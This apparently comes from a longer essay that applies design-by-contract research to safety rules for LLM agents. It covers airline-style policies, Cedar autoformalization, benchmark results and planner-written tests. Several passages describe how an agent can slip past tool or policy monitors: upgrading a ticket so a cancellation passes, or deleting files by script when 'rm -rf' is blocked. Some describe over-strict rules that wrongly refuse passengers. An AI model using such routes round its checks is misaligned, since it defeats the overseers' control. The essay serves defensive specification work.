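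Garlington also finds mistakes in the proposed precondition. It sets no lower limit, so it would accept −40,000, which doesn't fit into a 16-bit integer. In the online version of the article, the routine takes an integer, but the error occurred when the program converted a floating-point number to an integer. The program would therefore have failed before it evaluated the precondition. The printed version corrects the type but still has no lower limit. Two specialists wrote an incomplete check even though they knew exactly what had gone wrong.

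Garlington would have relied on testing the complete system with realistic flight data, which would have exposed the fault without assertions. Jézéquel replied that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary, and that the important step is to check a component's specification before reusing it. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, in which the navigation software was written, objected that almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash, so the case does not support choosing one language over another.

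The official inquiry supports part of what Jézéquel and Meyer say. In a passage quoted by another participant in that discussion, the inquiry board notes that the navigation system's specification didn't state the limits that followed from its design. The board thought that stating them would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's flight path. But the limits could have been stated in any document that the Ariane 5 engineers read, and code may have been a poor place for them. In an exchange between Meyer and Gillon (2000), Gillon points out that the project reused the whole navigation unit as a piece of equipment, not a software module. The Ariane 5 engineers therefore didn't need to write a new call to the routine, and might never have seen its precondition.

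On the evidence, "probably" is too strong. Jézéquel and Meyer make a good case that a component's limits should accompany it wherever people reuse it, but Garlington shows that the precondition would have helped only if many people had doubted an assumption they shared.

### Would the person who forgot the check remember the assertion?

The same argument came up again in 2014 after Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic, was discovered. A computer could send a server a short message and claim it was much longer, and the server would reply with whatever private data lay next to the message in its memory. David Wheeler, a security specialist, favoured run-time assertions in general but doubted they would have helped against Heartbleed. Neither the programmer nor the reviewer had realised the length needed checking, so they were unlikely to write an assertion about it.

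In a reply posted for Communications of the ACM, Meyer argues that contracts differ from scattered assertions because programmers start from a written specification of every routine, and writing it often reveals hidden assumptions. Meyer also recommends run-time monitoring for programs where a proof fails. He reports that Eiffel users find bugs this way all the time, but gives no figures, and admits that nobody can know whether Eiffel would have prevented Heartbleed.

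The interceptor experiment gives some support to both Wheeler and Meyer. Most of the students' checks detected nothing, as Wheeler would expect. But the students found half of the known faults they reported because writing checks made them read the code closely, which is much like the benefit Meyer describes. That benefit doesn't depend on running the checks.

### Checks written before the agent has a plan

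None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying their results to subgoal checks is an inference. The closest parallel is the stage when the students had only the requirements. An airline's staff know the policy and the tools, but they write the safety predicates before the model has made any plans. They can require a flown-status check before every cancellation because the policy names it. They are much less likely to think of a predicate against upgrading a ticket in order to cancel it.

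The low success rate of the students' first checks therefore probably applies most to faults that no written rule describes. Checks written in advance can work well when the rules are explicit, as ContrAgent's 98% on SOPBench suggests. An airline rule about the order of tool calls is also easier to turn into a check than a property of a geometric calculation.

Reading an agent's plans and recorded runs is the nearest equivalent to reading a program's code. If the parallel holds, people who read plans and runs to write better predicates will also notice faults that no predicate detects. But reading runs is less reliable than reading code, because the model may behave differently next time.

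The airline may face a further danger, similar to Ariane's, when it changes its model. Suppose the agent never invents a refund amount in a thousand test conversations, and the designers remove the check on the amount to save time. Their decision may be reasonable for that model, just as the engineers' analysis was correct for Ariane 4. But the next model may invent amounts, and nothing in the code would show that the designers had assumed it wouldn't. It would be safer to record the assumption and the model it applies to, and to test it again after every change of model.

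A checker built on the same model as the agent may share the agent's errors. The student's second program had a different author and a different algorithm, yet it mostly failed together with the first. Two copies of one model have the same training and read the same policy. If the agent decides that a cabin change doesn't count as a modification, the checker will probably agree, even with different instructions. A different model might share fewer of the agent's errors, but the interceptor experiment gives no reason to assume that its errors would be independent of the agent's.

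Ordinary code that reads the fare from the reservation record avoids one source of shared error, since it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the conversation. The code and the agent can still both be wrong if the record is out of date, or if the programmer misread the policy the same way the model did.

The airline can measure the problem by the share of mistakes the checker catches, rather than by its overall accuracy. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 50 of 1,000 test runs, and the checker accepts all 950 correct runs but detects only 10 of the mistakes. The checker is right in 960 runs, so its accuracy is 96%, but it has missed 40 of the 50 mistakes.

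## The work of writing and maintaining specifications

Somebody has to write every contract, check it, and update it when the software changes. Most programmers don't take on this work. In *Contracts in Practice*, Estler, Furia and colleagues (2012) studied 21 open-source projects that use contracts (eight in Eiffel, seven in C# and six in Java) across more than 7,700 revisions.

### Projects that kept their contracts

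Estler and colleagues included every project they could find that had at least 30 revisions and, in the latest revisions, contracts on at least 5% of its routines or classes. They screened 44 Java projects that officially used the contract language JML, and 38 did not qualify. Most of these projects therefore had very few contracts or very little history, even though their developers had declared that they used contracts.

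The sample also favours enthusiasts. Several of the projects are themselves tools for proving or testing programs, and one, AutoTest, comes from Estler and colleagues' own group. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on ten student projects and found several of the same trends.

In 14 of the 21 projects, at least 35% of public routines typically had a precondition or a postcondition, and in seven of those the share was at least half. In three other projects it was 15% or less. The shares stayed fairly stable except during major redesigns. In Eiffel's standard library, which has almost 20 years of history, the share settled at around 40%.

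Most of the contracts were simple. In the C# projects, 80 to 96% of preconditions included a check that a reference is not null, meaning that a variable points to an object. Preconditions and postconditions almost never included conditions about every element of a collection, such as "every passenger on this reservation has a seat".

Contracts also changed less often than code. For each revision, Estler and colleagues recorded whether any routine's code and contract had both changed, and whether any routine's code had changed without its contract. Revisions with code-only changes were more common in all 21 projects. Those changes include ones to routines that had no contract, but a smaller difference remained when such routines were excluded.

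Estler and colleagues take this as a sign of good design, in which the code behind a routine changes but what it guarantees to callers stays the same. The contracts may also be stable because they are simple. A condition like "the list is not null" still holds after almost any rewrite. An airline's 24-hour limit on cancellations is less stable because management can change it even if nobody touches the code.

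In three projects, the share of routines and classes with contracts fell as the project grew. Part of the fall came from merging large blocks of code with fewer contracts. Estler and colleagues suggest the rest may be "specification fatigue", which sets in when a project is large and each further contract brings less benefit. They think the effect is small if it exists at all, and that a mature project may simply need fewer new contracts. But their sample would have missed the worst cases, because a project whose developers had given up contracts altogether would have fallen below the 5% required in its latest revisions and been excluded.

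### Why programmers avoid annotations

Rosenblum gave two reasons in 1995 why programmers made little use of assertions. The available tools didn't work well with the compilers and other software that programmers already had. Programmers also didn't know which assertions were likely to find faults, partly because few people had published their experience with real systems. Some programmers felt that adding assertions was like "writing the program twice".

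Rosenblum's answer is that a good assertion doesn't repeat the code. A routine that finds the whole-number square root y of a number x can use any of several algorithms, but one line is enough to check the result:

y² ≤ x < (y + 1)²

For x = 10, this accepts only 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

Business rules often have no such shortcut. The right refund depends on the fare, the fee table and its exceptions. A full check on the amount has to apply the same rules as the refund program, so the complaint about writing the program twice is fair here.

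Leino's *Extended Static Checking* reviews ten years of work on two program checkers at Compaq. Without running the program, each checker translates it and its contracts into a logical formula, then searches for a case in which the program could go wrong. The contracts and other annotations added about 10% to the number of source lines. Leino thinks this is acceptable to teams that care about quality, because they already write similar things in comments.

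Getting started was harder. A team with a lot of existing code had to do a lot of work up front, and at least one member had to become an expert in the checker. Programmers could add annotations one class at a time, but in the group's limited experience with outsiders, this wasn't enough to persuade them to use it. Leino calls the reluctance to annotate programs the major obstacle to adoption.

The designers responded partly by requiring less work from programmers. With the older checker, programmers commonly wrote "this object is valid" as a precondition of every routine that used the object. The newer checker let them declare an invariant once and applied it to all the routines automatically. This was easier to use, but it could miss some errors that the older design would have caught. The newer checker also stopped enforcing modify clauses, because they were too burdensome for users. Neither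 checker looked for arithmetic overflow, an error closely related to the one that destroyed the first Ariane 5, because the designers expected many warnings of doubtful value.

Leino hoped that programmers would come to accept annotations as they had accepted type declarations, which they once resisted and now write without complaint. But in 2012, Estler and colleagues still described only a small minority of projects as systematically using formal specifications.

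### What agent programs check around the model

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* covers 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. At 82% of these call sites, developers wrote checks that run both before and after the call. It is harder to tell whether these are the right checks, because the code doesn't show which ones are missing.

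The researchers therefore had language-model agents draw up two contracts for each call, in separate steps:

- One agent reads the code around the call and describes what the call has to achieve. The description must stay true even if someone replaces the model's instructions and every existing check.
- Another agent sees only this description and works out the expected contract. It lists ways the call could fail and proposes conditions to prevent them. It keeps a condition only if it can give an example of a failure without it, if the condition rejects no legitimate behaviour, and if the other conditions don't already imply it.
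- A further agent sees only the code and lists the conditions that it enforces.
- The last agent compares the two contracts.

The separation exists because someone who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever its programmer overlooked. Leveson's students had more success after they read the code, but they were looking for mistakes in it, whereas the aim here is to find conditions that nobody wrote. All the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could have shared its errors. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, checking every item in most steps and a sample in the others.

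The programs fully met 37% of the 2,699 expected conditions. They met another 39% only for some values or on some paths through the code. A further 15% had no counterpart in the code, and in the remaining 9% the program enforced the condition too late or too weakly, or allowed what the condition forbade.

Only 5.3% of the call sites met their whole contract. This figure overstates the problem because missing a single condition is enough to fail. A call with four conditions, each met independently with a probability of 37%, would meet all four less than 2% of the time. The 37% figure is therefore more useful. Other analysts might also have written slightly different contracts, and not every unmet condition is dangerous.

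Conditions on the model's reply were unmet most often (72%), mostly because programs test the form of a reply more than its meaning. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, uses a model to check whether a user's topic is appropriate. The instructions call for an answer of "Yes." or "No." with a reason, but the code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it accepts the topic when the model replies with a lower-case "no" or refuses to answer.

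About 22% of the conditions that the programs set appear only in the model's instructions, with no code to check them. Among the conditions stated in the instructions, 67% are unchecked. Code can't test some of these, such as a request to reason carefully, but 268 of the unchecked conditions, in 27 systems, concern only the form of the reply. For example, the instructions in TradingAgents, which analyses stocks, call for at most eight indicators with exact names, but the program checks only that the reply contains a tool call. A few lines of code could count the indicators and compare the names, so the effort of writing checks can't fully explain why they are missing.

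Developers also don't seem to put their effort where the stakes are highest. Where the model's output decides what the program does next, 61% of the expected conditions were unmet, compared with 66% elsewhere.

### Who writes an agent's rules

Programmers wrote the contracts for programs in *Contracts in Practice* and in the work at Compaq, but someone else may write them for agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers and 21 products and found that people can write rules for an agent in 13 of the papers and 14 of the products.

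None of the 13 papers relies on ordinary users to write the rules. Developers or administrators write them in eight papers, security experts in one, and a language model in four, with a person reviewing the model's rules. (Wang and colleagues give the count for developers and administrators as nine but name eight papers, which fits the total.) Some products do let users write rules, such as the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor, where users can put their wishes in a plain-English file.

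The plain-English file is easy to write but weak, because the program passes it to the model as instructions, which the model may not follow. Separate code can enforce rules written in a formal language, but few users can write in one. Claude Code's users can avoid this trade-off by listing forbidden commands, which code then blocks, but such a list can't express a rule like "cancel only if no flight has departed".

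Wang and colleagues argue that human participation in security decisions is indispensable, citing its wide use in products. That use shows that companies find it practical, but not that people write good rules.

At an airline, the staff who know the policy write it in prose, and a programmer or a model turns it into formulas. The person who knows whether a cabin change counts as a modification may be unable to read the formula that encodes the answer. In Eiffel, a programmer can write a routine and its contract together, so this problem needn't arise.

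### Writing Soteria's rules

He and colleagues give one of the few reports of how much work it takes to write agent rules. A language model drafted Soteria's tool contracts and policy formulas. The researchers then went through the policy clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula.

| Domain | Tasks tested | Formulas | One of the rules |
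|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 24 | A change of passengers must keep their number the same |
| Shop | 114 | 33 | The agent must authenticate the customer before any change |
| Files, databases and office tools | 43 | 41 | The agent must read a file or list its folder before writing |

The work for each domain took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's output. Writing strong contracts for 21 Eiffel classes took far longer, a person-month, though the two jobs are quite different. The people who did the work for these domains had also designed the system, so an airline's own staff would probably need longer.

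The specification written in those few hours still had errors after the clause-by-clause check. He and colleagues found and corrected them while auditing their experimental results. Some formulas misstated the policy, and some policy rules had no formula. An airline would have to plan for a similar audit of recorded runs, or it would enforce the uncorrected rules on its passengers.

The published formula for who may cancel still seems too weak. It accepts any passenger with travel insurance, even one who has just changed their mind, whereas an example plan by He and colleagues also requires the reason for cancelling to be health or weather.

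The table also suggests that broader agents need more rules for the same amount of use. The shop has more than three tasks per formula, while the office tools have about one. These ratios describe only the tests, since further tasks could use the same formulas. But an agent that works with email, spreadsheets and servers needs rules for all of them, and has no single policy document to take them from.

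### Keeping the rules up to date

Estler and colleagues point out that contracts in active projects can't diverge far from the code, because a mismatch soon causes an error during testing. For an agent, only mismatches in one direction cause such errors.

Suppose the airline extends its cancellation limit from 24 to 48 hours. In Soteria, the limit appears in both a policy formula and the cancellation sub-plan. If someone updates only the formula, the old sub-plan still satisfies it, since any booking under 24 hours old is also under 48. An agent that follows the sub-plan will keep refusing to cancel 30-hour-old bookings, and no check will report a fault.

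If the airline instead shortens the limit to 12 hours and updates only the formula, the sub-plan will fail the next time the verifier checks it, because it permits something the rule now forbids. If someone forgets to relax a rule, passenger complaints may be the only sign of the mistake.

The rules need less upkeep when the model changes. A formula about cancellations applies to any model that requests one, while the effect of a written instruction depends on how the new model interprets it.

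### Why a contract for each subgoal doesn't pay

A contract is worth writing if

n × v > C

where C is the cost of writing and checking it, n is the number of times it applies, and v is the average harm it prevents each time. For a routine, n can be enormous. Programmers write the contract once, and it applies to every call for as long as the routine exists.

Suppose the 24 airline formulas took four hours to write, or ten minutes each. If the airline handles 1,000 cancellations a day, the flown-status rule takes 0.6 seconds of work per cancellation over its first day, and that average falls each day the rule stays in use. For a subgoal that comes up only once, the same ten minutes produce a single check. To write that contract, someone would also first have to work out what the agent is about to do and whether it is acceptable, and they could then approve or refuse the subgoal without writing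 a contract.

They would also have to do it while the passenger waits. Wang and colleagues note that new subgoals emerge while an agent works, so users can't specify every permission in advance. For example, when the agent upgraded a ticket in order to cancel it, no clause in the policy mentioned the subgoal "make this booking eligible for cancellation".

Variation in the wording of subgoals adds to the work. "Cancel the trip" and "get the passenger's money back" may lead to the same tool calls, but contracts on the subgoals themselves would have to cover both phrasings and any others the model produces. A language model could draft a contract for each new subgoal in seconds, but someone would still have to check each draft.

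Many subgoals recur, and a contract on a common one can be as worth the work of writing as a contract on a routine. But the airline then has to recognise the subgoal each time, which means giving it a fixed name and fixed arguments. In practice the contract attaches to a tool, a state of the records, or a standard procedure, all of which are more permanent than the subgoal.

### Attaching contracts to tools

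An airline agent with 15 tools can produce any number of subgoals but can act on them only through those tools. A contract on the cancellation tool therefore applies to every subgoal that involves a cancellation, including those nobody foresaw. Because the contract is checked at the tool itself, it also applies however the agent reaches the tool. By contrast, SWE-agent, a coding agent covered by *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, is meant to take one action per reply, but its code enforces this for only one of the model's possible reply formats.

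The simplest measure is to withhold tools that the agent doesn't need, but programs seldom do this. Where the expected contracts in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* required a limit on what the model could do at all, only 25% of the conditions had one.

Contracts on tools can't rule out a harmful purpose that an agent pursues through acceptable calls. A lookup of a passenger's itinerary is the same call whether the agent makes it to change a flight or to tell a stranger when the passenger will be away from home. Rules about the order of calls help with some combinations, but someone has to think of each combination. Fifteen tools can form 210 ordered pairs and 2,730 ordered triples, even without repeating a tool.

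Soteria's cancellation and modification formulas don't seem to rule out the upgrade, for example. They would block the cancellation at first, because the agent's last lookup showed the old cabin. But if the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, the record would show business class, and the cancellation would pass as long as no flight had been flown.

Very general tools are even harder to write specifications for. One of Soteria's rules for office tasks forbids "rm -rf", a command that deletes a folder and everything in it. An agent that can run programs could delete the same files with a short script, which the rule doesn't mention.

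### Attaching contracts to states

A condition on the airline's records covers every way of reaching a bad result, much as an object invariant in Leino's newer checker replaced a precondition on every routine. For example, a rule that the refunds on a reservation may never total more than the passenger paid would stop a double refund whether the agent was cancelling a trip, correcting an earlier mistake or pursuing a subgoal nobody had imagined. The airline writes this rule once and does not have to change it when the agent gets a new refund tool, if the tool uses the same records.

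Such a rule can't identify a harmful subgoal that ends in an acceptable state. If a passenger has two trips and the agent cancels the wrong one, the records still show a valid cancellation and a correct refund. The rule also misses an upgrade made only to allow a cancellation, and an itinerary sent to a stranger.

### Attaching contracts to a library of sub-plans

A sub-plan is the closest thing an agent has to a routine, because the verifier can check it once and many plans can then use it. Its contract can also describe the outcome of a whole procedure, which a contract on one tool can't do. The work of specification grows with the number of procedures instead of the number of requests. For now, He and colleagues produce the sub-plans with a language model and repeated verification, and leave automatic extraction from policy documents and past runs to future work.

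The library covers only the procedures written into it. Suppose a passenger asks to move a child from one parent's reservation to the other's, and the airline has no sub-plan for this. In Soteria's looser mode, the agent can improvise with the tools, so only the tool contracts and policy formulas protect the airline. The stricter mode blocks harmful improvisation without anyone having to describe it, but the passenger may have to wait for a human clerk.

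Even the stricter mode doesn't prevent harmful combinations of permitted procedures. A plan can run an upgrade sub-plan and then a cancellation sub-plan while satisfying both contracts, so blocking the combination requires a separate rule.

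## Contracts drafted by language models

Contracts take a lot of time to write by hand, so researchers have long tried to automate the work. The older method infers a contract from how existing code behaves. Newer systems give a language model the policy text and prompt it to write formal rules.

### Contracts inferred from program runs

Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, records the values of a program's variables each time a routine starts or ends. It puts those variables into a fixed list of templates, such as x ≠ 0 or x ≤ y, and discards every condition that fails in some run. It reports the rest as likely preconditions and postconditions.

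Some conditions survive by luck, so Daikon estimates how probable that is. Suppose a variable can take any of r values, all equally likely, and is never zero in n runs. The chance of this happening by coincidence is

(1 − 1/r)ⁿ

With 100 possible values, the chance is 37% after 100 runs and 5% after 300. Daikon reports the condition only if the chance is below a set limit.

This guards against accidents in the data, but the data come from the code, including its bugs. Because the cancellation tool in *τ²-Bench* never releases seats, for example, a tool like Daikon could infer this postcondition:

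```
seats[f] = old seats[f]
```

The contract correctly describes the faulty tool but specifies the opposite of what an airline wants, so a monitor that enforced it would accept the faulty tool and reject a repaired one.

In 2009 Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer compared the contracts Daikon inferred for Eiffel classes with those programmers had written for the same classes. Daikon found many correct conditions that the programmers had left out, but it missed a good share of theirs, and some of its own were wrong or useless. Inferred contracts could therefore strengthen the programmers' contracts but not replace them.

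An airline could still use inferred conditions to detect changes in the agent's behavior. If the agent never paid a refund above the fare in a thousand recorded conversations, but pays one after a change of model, someone should review the case.

### One airline rule, step by step

Autoformalization starts from the policy text, so a bug in the code needn't carry over into the contract. Take the airline's rule that travel insurance gives a full refund if the passenger cancels for health or weather reasons. A model might translate the part about cancelling into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services:

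```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when {
  resource.insured &&
  ["health", "weather"].contains(context.reason)
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. Here "resource" is the reservation, "context" holds the details of the request, and && means "and".

A program can then test the form of the rule. A parser checks the brackets and keywords. The program can compare the rule with a schema, which lists the available fields, to confirm that a reservation has a true-or-false field called "insured" and that a cancellation request includes a reason. It can also check for rules that can never apply or that contradict one another.

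Now suppose the model takes the sentence as a restriction on insured passengers and writes two rules instead:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when { resource.insured };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"cancel", resource)
when {
  resource.insured &&
  !["health", "weather"].contains(context.reason)
};
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and in Cedar a "forbid" overrides every "permit". This version also parses, uses only existing fields, and allows some cancellations while refusing others. Combined with the rule that business-class passengers may cancel for any reason, the two translations give these results:

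| Passenger | Correct translation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Economy, insured, ill | Allowed | Allowed |
| Economy, insured, changed plans | Refused | Refused |
| Business, uninsured, changed plans | Allowed | Allowed |
| Business, insured, changed plans | Allowed | Refused |

The mistranslation penalises business-class passengers for buying insurance. Someone who tried only the first three cases would approve it.

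That leaves the review to a person, as in Soteria, where He and colleagues validated the formulas a model had drafted. A plain-English explanation from a model could help the reviewer, but relying on it is risky. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that models explain access policies fluently but can't reliably work out exactly what a policy allows. This was true even when the models had to meet a specification taken from their own explanation.

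Their tool instead calculates the set of permitted requests from the policy itself and uses a language model only to simplify the result. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest sub-task. People apparently review formal rules much better when they can see which requests the rules allow.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Amazon's method, which uses a language model to translate policies into logic. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the method writes each rule both in ordinary language, which reviewers can read, and in SMT-LIB, a standard language for programs that decide whether conditions can all be true together. Amazon offers checks of this kind to its cloud customers. The ordinary-language version helps a reviewer only if it matches the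 formula. If the model misread the policy before writing either version, the two may match and still be wrong.

### Where the figure of 24.8 to 34.2% comes from

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Its main evidence is a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into the planning language PDDL were semantically correct.

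The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). *Planetarium* gave models a description of a planning problem, along with the available actions and predicates, and asked them to write the starting state and goal in PDDL. The problems involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles, and none involved safety rules.

Such a test is hard to grade because different texts can describe the same problem. For instance, if a goal puts a block on top of a tower, also stating that nothing lies on that block doesn't change the goal. The grading program turns each answer into a graph of objects and facts, and adds every goal fact that follows from the others. It then checks whether the objects can be matched so that the answer's graph is identical to the reference.

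Without special training, GPT-4o produced text that a parser could read in 96.1% of cases and a problem that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but the right problem in only 24.8%. Gemma 2 27B produced the right problem in 34.2% of cases after training on the task. Zuo and colleagues also tested o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2. The 24.8% and 34.2% figures each describe a single model from 2024, so they should not be read as a general range.

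Many of the errors had little to do with understanding the description. The test's versions of the block and ball problems don't divide objects into types, but models kept adding types, probably because they had seen versions with types in training. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran three models on about 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair. The shares of correct translations were:

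| Model | No worked example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score on 60 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. But the survey's figure was out of date for strong models by the time the survey appeared, at least for problems like these.

Results on problems with numbers and durations are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 produced problems that passed every automatic check in 93 to 100% of cases, but only 7 to 25% matched the reference exactly. A correct translation can fail to match the reference because it is written differently, so the true share of correct translations lies between these figures.

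One automatic check used another language model to compare the translation with the description. When Rosa and colleagues judged 24 translations by hand, the GPT-4.1-mini checker agreed with them on 13, barely better than chance. It rejected 8 of 17 faithful translations and accepted 3 of 7 unfaithful ones. These errors can make translations worse, because the system rewrites whatever the checker rejects. On one set of problems, 67% of GPT-4.1-mini's first drafts matched the reference, but only 57% did after the repairs.

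### From agent instructions to Cedar policies

Planning problems have a reference answer, which company policies usually lack. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried the full process on an agent that works with medical records. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. An ordinary program builds the schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
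2. Gemini 3 Pro writes Cedar rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy.
3. Cedar's own software checks the syntax and schema and looks for contradictions and for rules that have no effect. If it finds errors, the model tries again, up to three times.
4. Two further calls to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether the rules match the meaning of the policy.

The policy came from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they wrote one of 88 rules with the help of GPT-5.2. They then coded checks for 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar rules and compared the results with the hand-coded checks:

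| Recorded runs | Broke a hand-coded rule | Blocked by Cedar | Blocked among runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 23% | 58% | 94% |
| Ordinary tasks, hand-coded checks active | 0% | 56% | 99% |
| Manipulative requests | 62% | 82% | 100% |
| Manipulative requests, hand-coded checks active | 0% | 86% | 100% |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the higher block rate to the pipeline's wider coverage of the policy. The pipeline does cover more rules, but a monitor that blocked every change to a record would score 100% in the last column. Of the 84 ordinary runs in the first row that tried to change a record, Cedar stopped 79. Either nearly all of them broke the policy, and the agent can hardly do its job under it, or many of these blocks were false alarms.

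The counts for individual rules suggest a reason. The two rules that blocked most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. Each fired 416 times, which suggests that they fired together, perhaps on every attempted change. Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, so a rule about confirmation works only if the surrounding program records confirmations and passes them on. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but not how many tasks the agent could still complete. They do warn, however, that overly strict rules lead developers to switch protection off.

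They plan to add rules about the order of actions. Amazon already offers such rules in Dogwood, another open-source policy language, which can require one tool call before another or limit how often a call happens. Users can write these rules in ordinary language and have them translated automatically.

The experiment also shows how much a policy text can leave out. To make the comparison fair, Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints from Hong and colleagues' code, because these were "not derivable from the policy text alone". Of the 29 rules that blocked anything, 14 came from that code. They cover details such as which coding system a prescription must use. An airline's policy has similar gaps, which its programmers have probably filled in the booking software without telling the people who maintain the policy.

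### A planner that writes its own tests

Mondl and colleagues translate a policy once, before the agent starts work. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, which writes new postconditions for every task. VeriMAP comes closest to a contract on each subgoal, since the model that creates a subgoal also writes the test for it.

The planner splits a task into subtasks and names the outputs each must produce. It writes tests for each subtask, either as short Python programs or as instructions to a checking model. A cheaper model carries out the subtask, and the result must pass every test. After three failed attempts, the planner makes a new plan, and it may do so up to five times.

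Xu and colleagues compared this with a similar system in which a checking model sees only the subtask's instructions, and with a single agent that uses the planner's model for everything. With GPT-4.1 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks, the shares of correct answers were:

| Tasks | VeriMAP | General checker | Single agent (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 78.2% | 77.6% | 68.4% |
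| Short programs | 93.9% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Harder programs | 40.5% | 28.4% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics | 93.6% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 41.2% | 29.0% | 40.8% |

The planner's tests helped most on difficult problems with exact answers, but they could also reduce accuracy. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the news questions correctly, compared with 79.0% for the general checker and 84.4% for Claude working alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that planning such a task well can be harder than doing it.

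One Olympiad problem shows a good test at work. It asks whether some number x is never a solution of this equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The cheaper model solved the equation for a, found that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both as answers. The general checker accepted both answers, but VeriMAP's planner had written a Python test that put each number back into the equation. The left side is always 16 when x = 2, so 2 is never a solution, but it is always 0 when x = −2, so −2 is a solution for every a. The test rejected −2, and the model corrected its answer.

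Even so, on the Olympiad problems VeriMAP accepted a wrong answer in 55.4% of cases. If that is a share of all the problems, as it seems to be, then nearly all of the 58.8% that ended with a wrong answer had passed the planner's tests. The tests may have caught more errors than these figures show, because the system retries a rejected answer and may correct it. But a user who sees that an answer has passed learns little about whether it is right.

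The tests can also be too strict. On the harder programs, VeriMAP rejected correct work in 21.6% of cases, while the general checker never did.

In the Olympiad example, the planner interpreted the problem correctly and the cheaper model made a mistake. Suppose instead that an airline's planner wrongly treats insurance as covering every reason for cancelling. It writes the subtask "cancel the insured reservation" and tests that the reservation was insured and that its status is now "cancelled". Both tests pass even if the passenger simply changed their mind, which the insurance doesn't cover. The tests would catch the cancellation of the wrong booking, but they miss the mistake about insurance because the subtask and the tests both contain it. Human-written programs and checks shared errors in a similar way in the interceptor experiment, but here the same model writes both from a single reading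 of the task.

VeriMAP's division of labour makes such a mistake harder to notice, because the models that carry out the subtasks never receive the original request and so can't check the plan against it. The equation gave the Python test a standard that didn't depend on the planner's judgment. A policy formula that someone has reviewed beforehand could provide such a standard for the airline, but only if the planner can't rewrite it.

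### PolicyBank and the authority to revise a rule

Sometimes the policy itself is wrong, and a faithful translation then enforces the error. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, look at three kinds of gap between a written policy and what the organisation wants:

- The text gives examples that the agent takes as a complete list. The insurance rule names health and weather, though the airline would accept other unforeseen reasons.
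- The text leaves out an exception. A shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of the product, though someone with a broken chair should be able to get the same chair.
- The text links two things that should be separate. The airline offers compensation for a delay only if the passenger also wants to change or cancel, though it means to compensate anyone who was delayed.

PolicyBank keeps separate notes on how to apply the policy document, arranged by what each tool can do, without changing the document itself. Before deployment, a developer runs test conversations and marks each result as right or wrong, optionally with an explanation. After each task, a model reads the conversation and the feedback, and adds or revises a note if the policy seems to be at fault. The agent looks up the notes in later conversations.

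Choi and colleagues tested this on tasks from an extended version of *τ-bench*. They started from tasks that four leading models had consistently failed because of such gaps, and wrote three variations on each. On the 21 airline variations, Gemini 3 Pro had these results:

| Feedback | Correct in a single attempt | Correct in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% |
| Right or wrong only | 31% | 0% |
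| Right or wrong, with an explanation | 74% | 48% |
| Clarification written by a person | 90% | 87% |

The explanations, which contain much of the answer, accounted for most of the difference. One example states that the agent should offer compensation whether or not the passenger wants to change the booking, which is almost the corrected rule. PolicyBank seems good at turning a correction into a general rule, but there is little evidence that it can discover what an airline wants on its own.

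Correcting a rule can make it too permissive. An airline agent at first refused to cancel an insured booking for any reason other than health or weather. After a developer's correction, the revised note let the agent solve variations on that task, but also led it to cancel for a passenger who wasn't entitled to a cancellation. A further correction limited the rule to unforeseen reasons and excluded voluntary ones. The variations had not revealed the problem because cancelling was the correct action in all of them. An airline that tests a revision should include requests that the agent must still refuse.

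The new boundary is also unclear. In one variation, the passenger's reason is a "change of plans" and the expected result is apparently a cancellation, although many people would call that reason voluntary.

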